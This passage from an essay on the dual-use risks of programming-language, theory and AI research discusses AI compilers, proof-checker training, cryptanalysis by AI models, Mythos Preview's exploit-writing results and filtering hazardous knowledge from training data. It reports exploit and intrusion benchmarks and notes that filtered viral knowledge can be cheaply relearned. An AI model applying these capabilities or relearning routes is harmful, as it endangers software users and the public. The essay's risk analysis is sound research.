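This takes one run for each weight, plus one for L(w), so a network with a billion weights would need about a billion runs. Automatic differentiation finds all the effects at once. It breaks the program into simple steps and applies the chain rule of calculus from the last step back to the first. For example, if L = f(g(w)), then dL/dw = f′(g(w)) × g′(w). The calculation takes at most about five times as many operations as running the program once.

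Programming-language researchers deserve only part of the credit for the backward method of computing derivatives. Seppo Linnainmaa described it in 1970, in a master's thesis about rounding errors, and neural-network researchers developed the special case called backpropagation. Language researchers later helped extend the method to ordinary programs with loops and functions. AI could have advanced without that help, though more slowly. The team behind AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, wrote its derivative code by hand.

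Compilers affect cost more directly. LLVM began in 2000 as a general compiler project at the University of Illinois, and Nvidia later built its compiler for graphics chips on it. LLVM's founders could hardly have foreseen that AI companies would train their models on such chips. Triton's relevance to AI, by contrast, was obvious from the start, because Philippe Tillet, then a doctoral student at Harvard, presented it in 2019 as a language and compiler for neural-network calculations. OpenAI released a version in 2021, and PyTorch, the most widely used AI research software, now generates code with it.

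PyTorch's developers reported in 2024 that, in tests on more than 180 models, their new compiler trained models about 1.4 times as fast on average and ran them about 2.3 times as fast. That training speedup cuts training time by about 29%. Large AI companies can pay engineers to tune their most important code by hand, so they probably gain less from such a compiler than small laboratories do.

Compilers for AI benefit everyone who trains or runs neural networks, whether they use them to look for tumours or for demonstrators. A student who left computer vision because of surveillance and then worked on these compilers would make nearly all computer vision cheaper, including surveillance.

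### Proof checkers and the training of AI

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks, step by step, the proofs people write in it. Leonardo de Moura, who had created Z3, started Lean in 2013 to combine proofs that people write with proofs that computers find. More than 750 contributors have since added over 270,000 theorems.

AI developers can use such a checker to train models without anyone having to read the proofs. The model writes several proofs of a statement, and the checker accepts or rejects each one. In one common method, an accepted proof gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, and the system weights each attempt by how far its reward is from the average. If 3 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is about 0.19, so training makes the successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.81, and the failed ones less likely, with a weight of 0.19.

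Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that proof checking suits language models because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes, and the model has to try again. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way using Lean, and in 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, applied the same idea to software, training models with rewards from a program verifier.

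People don't have to write all the exercises themselves. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes mathematics written for another proof assistant and automatically produces a theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. AI models completed verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook.

Someone who joined the Lean project in 2013 could hardly have expected any of this, since no language model could then write a useful proof. In Bliss's terms, the use was justifiably unforeseen. A student who joins in 2026 can be expected to foresee such uses, especially now that Anthropic reports that Claude has written a Lean-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

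AI reasoning depends only partly on proof assistants. Developers also train models on mathematics problems with known numerical answers and on programming exercises with automatic tests, neither of which requires a proof assistant such as Lean. Proof assistants matter most when there is no simple answer to check against, as in long proofs.

Training a model to prove theorems could help both defenders and attackers. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it, and such proofs would help defenders. But the training also makes the model more capable for anyone who can use it. The added misuse risk depends on whether a model that gets better at proving theorems also gets better at tasks such as breaking into computers.

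### How safe the field is

Programming-language research poses little direct hazard outside program analysis. Researchers who work on program analysis can reduce the hazard by privately reporting the flaws they find and giving developers time to fix them.

The indirect risk is larger than the direct one, and most of it now seems to come through AI. A compiler improvement that makes all AI 1% cheaper to run helps harmful uses about as much as 1% more computing power would. One researcher's share of such an improvement is usually small, and companies have strong reasons to find the same savings themselves. But AI compilers and systems for training models on proofs are still poor choices for someone who wants to avoid contributing to AI misuse.

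Memory safety has the best evidence of a defensive benefit. A fast, memory-safe alternative to C, had the software industry adopted one in the 1980s, might have prevented a large share of the break-ins since then. Verification can protect against more kinds of error, but little of the world's software has been verified so far. A student who wants to reduce misuse therefore has good reason to choose memory safety or verification, but much less reason to choose programming languages as a whole.

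## Is theoretical computer science or mathematics a low-risk choice?

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), a short defence of his life's work, the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that "real mathematics has no effects on war". He meant deep and beautiful work such as number theory (the study of whole numbers, especially primes), which had no military use that he knew of. He also counted Einstein and Dirac as real mathematicians, and called relativity and quantum mechanics almost as "useless" as number theory (quoted in Today in Science History). He knew that armies needed ballistics and aerodynamics, but he thought those subjects too ugly and dull to count as real mathematics.

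If Hardy was right, theory would suit a student who fears misuse better than programming languages would. Skovsmose, in *Hardy’s deep sigh*, calls Hardy's view the "thesis of innocence" and criticises it. Hardy's own examples partly test it.

Relativity was connected to weapons before the book came out. In December 1938 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used E = mc² to work out how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus would release. Physicists could have built the bomb from measurements alone, so relativity did more to explain it than to make it possible. GPS, which the US military built, is a clearer military use. Because of relativity, clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels about 11 kilometres in that time, so without a correction, positions would soon be wrong by kilometres. The same GPS signals guide both bombs and ambulances. As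 the mathematics magazine Plus notes, quantum mechanics has also found uses, including in the technology behind the internet.

Number theory went longer without a military use. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly devised a way to encrypt messages with prime numbers. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found the same method independently in 1977, and it became known as RSA. Hardy had written only that a warlike use seemed very unlikely for many years, and Cocks's work came 33 years later, which fits that prediction. But 33 years is shorter than the 45-year career of someone who starts a doctorate at 22 and retires at 67.

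Secrecy can also make a mathematician wrong about the present. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski used the theory of permutations, a branch of algebra, to work out the wiring of the German army's Enigma cipher machine. Hardy could not have known this when he wrote. Hardy's own work also proved useful. In a letter to *Science*, he worked out how gene frequencies behave over the generations, which according to MacTutor made him a founder of population genetics. Police laboratories now use the result to calculate how rare a DNA profile is.

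### How RSA uses prime numbers

RSA lets anyone encrypt a message that only the recipient can read. With very small numbers, it works like this:

1. The recipient picks two secret primes, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, along with another number, 3.
2. The recipient calculates (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and looks for a private number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. The number 27 works, because 3 × 27 = 81.
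3. To send the number 7, the sender calculates 7³ = 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13.
4. The recipient raises 13 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 7.

The last step recovers the message because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. An eavesdropper sees 55, 3 and 13. The obvious way to find 27 is to factor 55 into 5 and 11. Factoring 55 is easy, but a typical key today has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits.

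Nobody has proved that factoring the large numbers used in RSA is hard. Cryptographers trust RSA because many people have looked for a fast method and failed. Research on factoring therefore helps both attackers, who want a faster method, and defenders, who need to know how long a key must be.

The best known method for large numbers, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. The work it takes to factor a number N grows roughly as

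exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

In September 2026 two people used AI coding agents to break the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips. Weis said many organisations with data centres full of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

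By the formula above, factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit key, and factoring a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much as the 896-bit key. The records therefore show that old devices with short keys are at risk, but they are of little use to someone attacking modern devices. They also came from better engineering, so avoiding new theorems about factoring would not have prevented them.

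### Whether theorists are responsible for how power shifts

Hardy thought real mathematics tended toward neither good nor ill. Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, argues that cryptography is not neutral in this way. It "rearranges power" because it determines who can do what with which information. Rogaway, a cryptographer, complained that most of his academic colleagues saw their field as a "politically neutral game", in a passage that appears in Computational Complexity's *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016).

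Rogaway was responding to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about how much of the world's communication the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners were collecting. By then, academics had published decades of work on encryption. Rogaway considers their inability to deal with mass surveillance a failure of the field and wants them to develop better ways to resist it.

One of his examples is identity-based encryption, an elegant piece of mathematics that lets people use an email address as a public key. It is convenient, but it shifts power to a central authority, which issues everyone's private key and can therefore read everyone's messages. Ordinary public-key encryption is also elegant, but it shifts power to individuals because they make their own keys.

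People in the field responded to the essay. A post on Computational Complexity, a blog by theorists, urged people to read it even if they disagreed with it. On a cryptography mailing list, Senderek (2015) agreed in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* that the moral dimension is fundamental, because cryptography can empower people or take away their freedom. In *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, a cryptographer who was a graduate student at the time recalls finding the essay reassuring.

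Rogaway's argument may have limits. Mass surveillance depends heavily on laws, budgets and companies that hold unencrypted data, and theorists control none of these. Strong encryption also protects criminals, so a student who worries most about organised crime may not welcome the shift in power that Rogaway wants. Many theorists also work on questions that don't visibly shift power either way.

Rogaway's argument seems strong for work like his example, identity-based encryption. Its definition specifies who holds the keys, so a theorist can see the shift in power before proving anything. The argument seems weaker for a theorem about the spacing of primes, which involves no keys or authority. The theorist who proves it can hardly be responsible for shifting power in a direction that nobody can yet foresee.

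### Weaknesses in encryption already in use

Cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break encryption, is the area of theory with the most obvious direct hazard. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to move to different algorithms rather than fix a bug.

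The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) collects what outsiders have worked out or heard. For instance, the security expert Bruce Schneier says a reliable source told him that P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve method, was broken. Cryptographers may call a system broken long before anyone can use the attack to read messages. If the rumour is true, the problem again comes from number theory, which includes the study of elliptic curves.

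Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. This is a good argument when a replacement exists, as it does here, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027. But the replacement can't protect old messages, because anyone who has already recorded the encrypted traffic can decrypt it once a practical attack exists.

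It's also unclear who found the weaknesses first. Soghoian points out that the NSA claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States. Only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency already knew about them. If a theorist declines to look for a weakness, someone who won't report it may find it instead.

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026, from Reuters) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Soghoian told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway, and that there was "no way to maintain a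 monopoly over math".

Cryptanalysis does least harm when it comes before anyone relies on a system. HAWK was a candidate for a new standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It had been open to public attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) announced an attack that significantly weakened it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work needed to break the HAWK-512 version fell from 2^150 to 2^108 operations, which is about 4 trillion times less but still impractical. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, HAWK's designers had known of the attack since June and withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public. Because HAWK was still only a candidate, no bank or hospital had to change anything.

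### The lattice results

The replacement for RSA and elliptic curves relies mostly on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a particular spot is very hard when the grid is described awkwardly, and cryptographers believe it is hard even for quantum computers. Some lattices are structured, meaning they contain an algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient. ML-KEM, a US standard that Chrome and Safari already support, uses structured lattices (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

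On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. One of Anthropic's internal models had found the algorithm. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly as n^(log n) for lattices made of a fixed number of structured pieces, where n measures the size of each piece.

Suppose an attack used to take exactly 2^n steps, where n is the size of the pieces, and now takes n^(log₂ n). If designers doubled n from 256 to 512, the old attack would go from 2^256 to 2^512 steps, but the new one only from 2^64 to 2^81. Larger pieces would therefore add much less security than designers had expected.

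The algorithm actually needs far more computation, because the amount also grows very quickly with the number of pieces. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and adds pieces to increase security. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve this part of the algorithm.

Anthropic had shared the work with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. CIRG nevertheless expects people to improve the attack soon and recommends systems that can switch algorithms quickly.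 The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) also assessed the results. It remains confident in its post-quantum standards and wants organisations to adopt them faster.

The direction of this attack was not a complete surprise. In June 2026 the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had argued that no expert would still base security on ideal lattices, the simplest kind of structured lattice.

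Other results in the same collection help defenders by strengthening the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG regards these results as meaningful evidence that systems based on such lattices would resist quantum computers. Anthropic also found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

So one project produced both an attack and evidence of security. That is normal in cryptography, because trying to prove a system secure may reveal why the proof fails, and a failed attack may suggest a proof. A student who chooses to work on lattices can't choose which kind of result they will get.

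### Results about what is possible

Most theorems neither weaken a system nor protect one. They tell people what computers could do in principle.

Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest way to supply several towns from several warehouses, when the goal and the limits are all simple sums. George Dantzig devised the simplex method, the standard technique, in 1947 while working for the US Air Force, so the subject was never innocent in Hardy's sense. The method treats the possible plans as a many-sided solid and moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best corner.

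In November 2026 OpenAI settled two famous questions about linear programming. One was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short walk along the edges of a flat-sided solid always connects any two of its corners. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, reports that OpenAI disproved it. He and others had tried to settle it in an open online collaboration in 2010. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, thinks the disproof has limited practical relevance. The smallest solid in OpenAI's construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real software uses tricks that the conjecture doesn't cover.

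OpenAI also found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Earlier methods that theorists could prove efficient might need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in a problem had more digits, but this one doesn't. Military planners already have fast software for such problems, so the result gives them no evident advantage.

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. The usual algorithm takes about n log n operations for n measurements. OpenAI proved that in the standard theoretical model about n√(log n) are enough, and that no method can do better. For a million measurements, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, but the theorem leaves out constant factors that could cancel the saving. If engineers made the transform faster on real chips, both radar operators and hospitals that run MRI scanners would benefit. The result has no evident use in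 weapons by itself, but many weapons use Fourier transforms.

A result can also help attackers in theory even if it is useless in practice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns puzzles in which on–off switches must be set to satisfy many small rules. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, and each extra switch doubles the number. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve these puzzles also grows exponentially, whatever the method. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026.

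Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm simply tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches or rules. No computer could store such a puzzle. Yet CIRG mentioned on 30 November that researchers had already used the refutation in slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. These attacks are far from practical, but they applied a theorem in complexity to cryptanalysis within five weeks of its announcement.

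### Whether AI shortens the path from theorem to use

A field's distance from applications protects people mainly because its results take time to reach practical use. Mathematics is the field most distant from patents, and at each step someone has to read a result, understand it, see a use for it and do the next piece of work. AI models can now do parts of all this. Anthropic's model, with a human researcher involved, took about 60 hours to develop and verify the HAWK attack, which experts had had years to find. CIRG used AI models to improve the lattice attack and estimate its cost, which is the step between a theorem and a practical threat.

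AI doesn't remove every delay. The lattice attack needs a large quantum computer that nobody has built, and programming can't make 2^1000 operations feasible. People can also be slow to understand what a model writes. Xu Yue (2026) reports in *China Science Daily* that Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two theorists who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, found OpenAI's first version of the refutation "completely unreadable". He and two colleagues produced a clearer version before the refutation's release.

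The cases so far are also mostly from cryptography, where problems are precise and a program can check whether an attack works. A use for a theorem in biology or weapons design would be harder for a model to test. Still, a student who chose theory because applications take 20 years should no longer count on that delay. The cases don't show that armies now apply results in geometry within weeks, only that the delay can be shorter than it was.

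AI also makes individual theorists more replaceable. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews applicants one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* (Verdugo, 2026) proves a general version in which the employer picks a group under certain constraints. ChatGPT produced the proof in a conversation on 15 September 2026. Two days later, while preparing to post it, Verdugo found that another team had posted the same theorem the day before, with an essentially identical approach.

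Such coincidences had become much rarer among inventors since the nineteenth century. If AI makes them common again in theoretical research, avoiding a dangerous problem will delay its solution by less, and proving a protective result may bring it forward by only a few days.

### How the subfields differ

Risk varies within theory, so a student who chooses it still has to choose an area. Cryptanalysis has by far the greatest direct hazard, though it is also how cryptographers learn which systems to trust. As with program analysis, the harm depends largely on whether researchers report a weakness privately and whether users can replace the system in time. Designing encryption and proving it secure usually protects people, although Rogaway's example shows that it can also give one organisation everyone's keys.

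Algorithms research has little direct hazard outside cryptography. Its better results are general-purpose tools, so its indirect hazard depends on how many people can run them. A matroid theorem about hiring is a safer choice than a faster way to multiply matrices, which would reduce the computation needed for nearly all AI if it worked well on real chips.

Complexity theorists study which problems are hard, and most of their results change no software. Their work is riskiest where encryption relies on an unproved assumption that a problem is hard, because refuting the assumption can expose the encryption to attack. They have also produced useful protections, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which date from the 1980s and let someone prove a statement without revealing why it is true. In 2014, researchers at Princeton and Microsoft proposed using the idea to let inspectors confirm that a nuclear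 warhead is genuine without learning its design.

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how computers learn from examples, is the theoretical field closest to the harms that made Joseph Redmon leave computer vision. In 1988 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method only slightly better than guessing could be turned into a very accurate one. Robert Schapire proved that it could, and in 1995 he and Yoav Freund turned the idea into a practical algorithm, AdaBoost. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones used a version of it to detect faces in live video. It took 13 years to get from an abstract question to one of the basic tools of surveillance, and the researchers had no help from AI.

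Learning theory overlaps with research on differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen noise to statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data went into them. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. A student who likes learning theory but worries about surveillance could work on privacy and use much of the same mathematics.

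## Does improving harmless AI skills also improve harmful ones?

Ideas usually take years to pass from one field of human research to another, but a general-purpose AI model can carry a skill from one task to another within a single training run. When developers train a model to repair programs, they adjust the same weights it uses when asked to break into them. Any resulting spillover would not appear in citation records.

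A student who works on AI for programming or mathematics therefore needs to know what else improves along with the skill they intend to improve. Citation data are little help with this, but experiments can help because researchers can test a model on other tasks before and after training it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at attacking software. Carlini and colleagues say the company did not explicitly train it to do this. They say the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements made the model better at repairing software flaws. Anthropic (2026) also reported large gains over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many tests unrelated to security.

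An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner wouldn't allow. Anthropic tested how well its models could write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program and had a working exploit by the next morning.

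The Firefox test covered only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, without some of the browser's other defences, so the 181 exploits can't be counted as working attacks on Firefox users. Anthropic's statement that these abilities were "not explicitly trained" means only that it did not aim for them. Training the model on large amounts of public text and code probably still exposed it to many security manuals and bug reports.

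The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

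The AI Security Institute reports that a newer version of the same model completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. But nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

Mythos Preview's leap in exploit writing was real, though its size is uncertain and some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

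The evidence of a leap in finding flaws is weaker. In May 2026, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered companies up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to check their software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI points to curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

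### A model that Anthropic didn't train to hack

Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, is a better test of whether hacking ability follows from general ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company "intentionally avoided" training it on security tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results for both models and for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

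| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Open-source targets where the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets where it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 made about six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic didn't deliberately train either model to hack. The two models differ in many ways that Anthropic hasn't published, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. But a sixfold rise is hard to explain unless training for other purposes, such as programming and long office tasks, caused most of it.

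The comparison with Mythos 5 shows that hacking involves more than one skill. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests of general ability and was almost as good at finding flaws, but it was much worse at turning them into exploits. In the British institute's simulated company network, it did about as well as the Mythos models and finished in 8 of 10 attempts. Finding flaws and working through a long attack therefore seem to follow general ability closely, while exploit writing also depends on something else that Anthropic's published results don't identify.

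General training doesn't always produce much hacking ability. Anthropic did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for security work, and it completed only 3.3% of the multi-stage attacks. Harmful skills also improve at different rates. Even without its safety training, Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run a political influence campaign by itself.

A developer might try to limit a model's hacking skills while improving its other skills. Anthropic experimented with this while training Claude Opus 4.7, which was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. It was also weaker in general, so the comparison doesn't show whether the experiment worked. With Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on restricting some users' access to skills the model still has. Separate software lets users look for flaws in source code, which developers normally have, but blocks requests to find them in finished programs, which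 attackers more often work from.

### What carries over from mathematics

Companies rarely publish enough about their training to show which part of it improved which skill, but academic researchers can run cleaner experiments on smaller models. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights only on mathematics problems, using two methods.

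In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by a stronger model. In the second, reinforcement learning, it learned from its own attempts, as in training with a proof checker, but with rewards for correct final answers. Both methods improved its mathematics, but they had very different effects on everything else. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitating solutions |
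|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Health-care exam questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning got better at programming, even though this training included no programming exercises. The model trained to imitate solutions got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 reasoning models trained by other groups. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other subjects, and skills again transferred more widely with reinforcement learning than with imitation.

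They measure the spread with a transferability index:

T = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

For reasoning tests outside mathematics, the reinforcement-learning model scored about 80, which would mean that other reasoning improved almost as much as mathematics. Without the planning test, where the model's result rose sixfold from a very low start, the same formula gives about 15. The starting model had not been trained to answer questions, so some of the gain in planning may only reflect learning to give answers in the expected form. The much smaller rise in programming, from 29.7% to 40.6%, is more believable evidence of how mathematics training affects other skills.

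One possible reason imitation spreads less is that the model picks up its teacher's habits and loses some of its own skills, while reinforcement learning teaches it a way of reasoning that is useful outside mathematics. Huan and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. Imitation changed the model's choice of words far more than reinforcement learning did, including many words irrelevant to the task. Reinforcement learning mostly affected logical words such as "but" and "so".

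A second experiment suggests that method carries over more than topic. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, trained five models on worked solutions that matched the test problems either in topic or in approach. For a probability problem solved by double counting (counting the same things in two ways), the training solutions might cover either other probability problems or double counting in combinatorics. Matching the approach worked better in all 40 comparisons.

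If this holds outside mathematics, an application's name is a poor guide to which other skills will improve. For example, bug repair and hacking both require working out how a program handles input its author didn't expect, even though they sound like different topics.

Neither experiment tested hacking, though. Mathematics training improved programming in one fairly small model, and programming gains seem to improve hacking in much larger ones. Together, these findings make it reasonable to infer that mathematics training could improve hacking, but none of these studies tested that directly.

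### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some harmful tasks depend on facts that a model is unlikely to work out for itself, such as which changes make a particular virus more infectious. If a model learns these facts from a small part of its training data, developers may be able to remove that part and keep the model's other abilities.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that were ignorant of medicine but still knew biology, the field closest to it. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They hid individual medical words and word fragments from models of up to 1.8 billion weights during training. The largest model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities.

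Filtering also worked better in larger models. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold reduction in computing power, and it damaged biology skills more for the same effect on medical skills.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) used material closer to the real danger. The researchers removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining data. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. The resulting models did no better than chance when judging possible answers to biothreat questions one at a time, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

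Both results come from models far less capable than Mythos Preview, and from tests of factual recall. Knowing fewer facts about viruses would make a model less useful to a terrorist, but O'Brien and colleagues found that when they gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. The filter had removed the facts but not the ability to reason about them, so a model that can search the internet may regain much of what it lost. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the same passage may not need the model.

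They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, and much less well for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. By that reasoning, hacking skills would be hard to filter out. A developer could remove security manuals, but much of what an attacker needs to know is how ordinary software works, and that knowledge is spread throughout the code a programming model learns from. None of these filtering experiments tried to remove hacking skills, so this is a guess.

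### How much general biology helps with viruses

Researchers can measure this more directly in protein models, which are AI systems that learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins instead of in words. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone could also misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models on data with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

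As the models grew, those trained without viral data still got better at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but they gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered models did. For other proteins they gained 99% as much, so removing the viral data made almost no difference there. Roughly a third of the improvement on viral proteins therefore came from learning about proteins in general, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). The rest depended on viral data.

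The average loss came mostly from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the filter made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. A developer who left out viral data and reported the average loss could therefore give a false sense of security about flu.

Anyone with the missing data can also retrain the model on it. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance in their largest model with less than $80 of computing. Retraining a filtered language model is cheap too, but suitable text may be expensive to collect, whereas viral protein sequences are already in public databases. O'Brien and colleagues note that a set of harmless practice data and test questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a dangerous set would also need experts willing to help.

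Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made relearning harder by pushing medical knowledge out of a model during training. To catch up, that model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only been trained without medical data. The method is much more useful against someone with little text to train on than against a government.

### Choosing between AI applications

Of the applications a student might choose, improving general programming ability has the clearest link to misuse. The skills that help a model repair software also help it attack software, and Opus 5 shows that avoiding security tasks in training doesn't prevent this. Defenders gain from the same skills, so the work isn't necessarily harmful on balance, but a student can't make it safe by working only on harmless exercises. A better choice would be a project that itself makes software harder to attack,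 such as using an existing model to move old code into memory-safe languages.

Research on AI for mathematics is probably safer than research on AI for programming, because it affects hacking less directly. But it still carries risk, especially when it produces new reinforcement-learning methods. Skills learned through reinforcement learning seem to transfer more widely than skills learned by imitation, and other developers can apply the new methods to programming or any other task whose answers a computer can check.

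In biology the student has more control, because much of the dangerous ability depends on the training data. Someone building a protein model to find better industrial enzymes can leave out viral proteins with little effect on the model's usefulness, while someone working on vaccines can't and may have to restrict access to the model instead. But a student who makes general models better at science overall can't assume that their dangerous biology skills won't improve too, since Opus 5 also improved on Anthropic's tests of chemical and biological weapons knowledge.

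The size of the contribution also depends on whether the student changes a general model. Using an existing model to schedule hospital appointments doesn't change its weights, so it doesn't make the model better at hacking unless the developer later trains on data from the project. Students can also build a small specialised model, and for those worried about misuse, the best reason to do so may be that it keeps skills from spreading. Redmon's satellite model may help someone find a target, but improving its maps of deforestation won't enable it to write an exploit.

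## Does defensive and AI safety research stay defensive?

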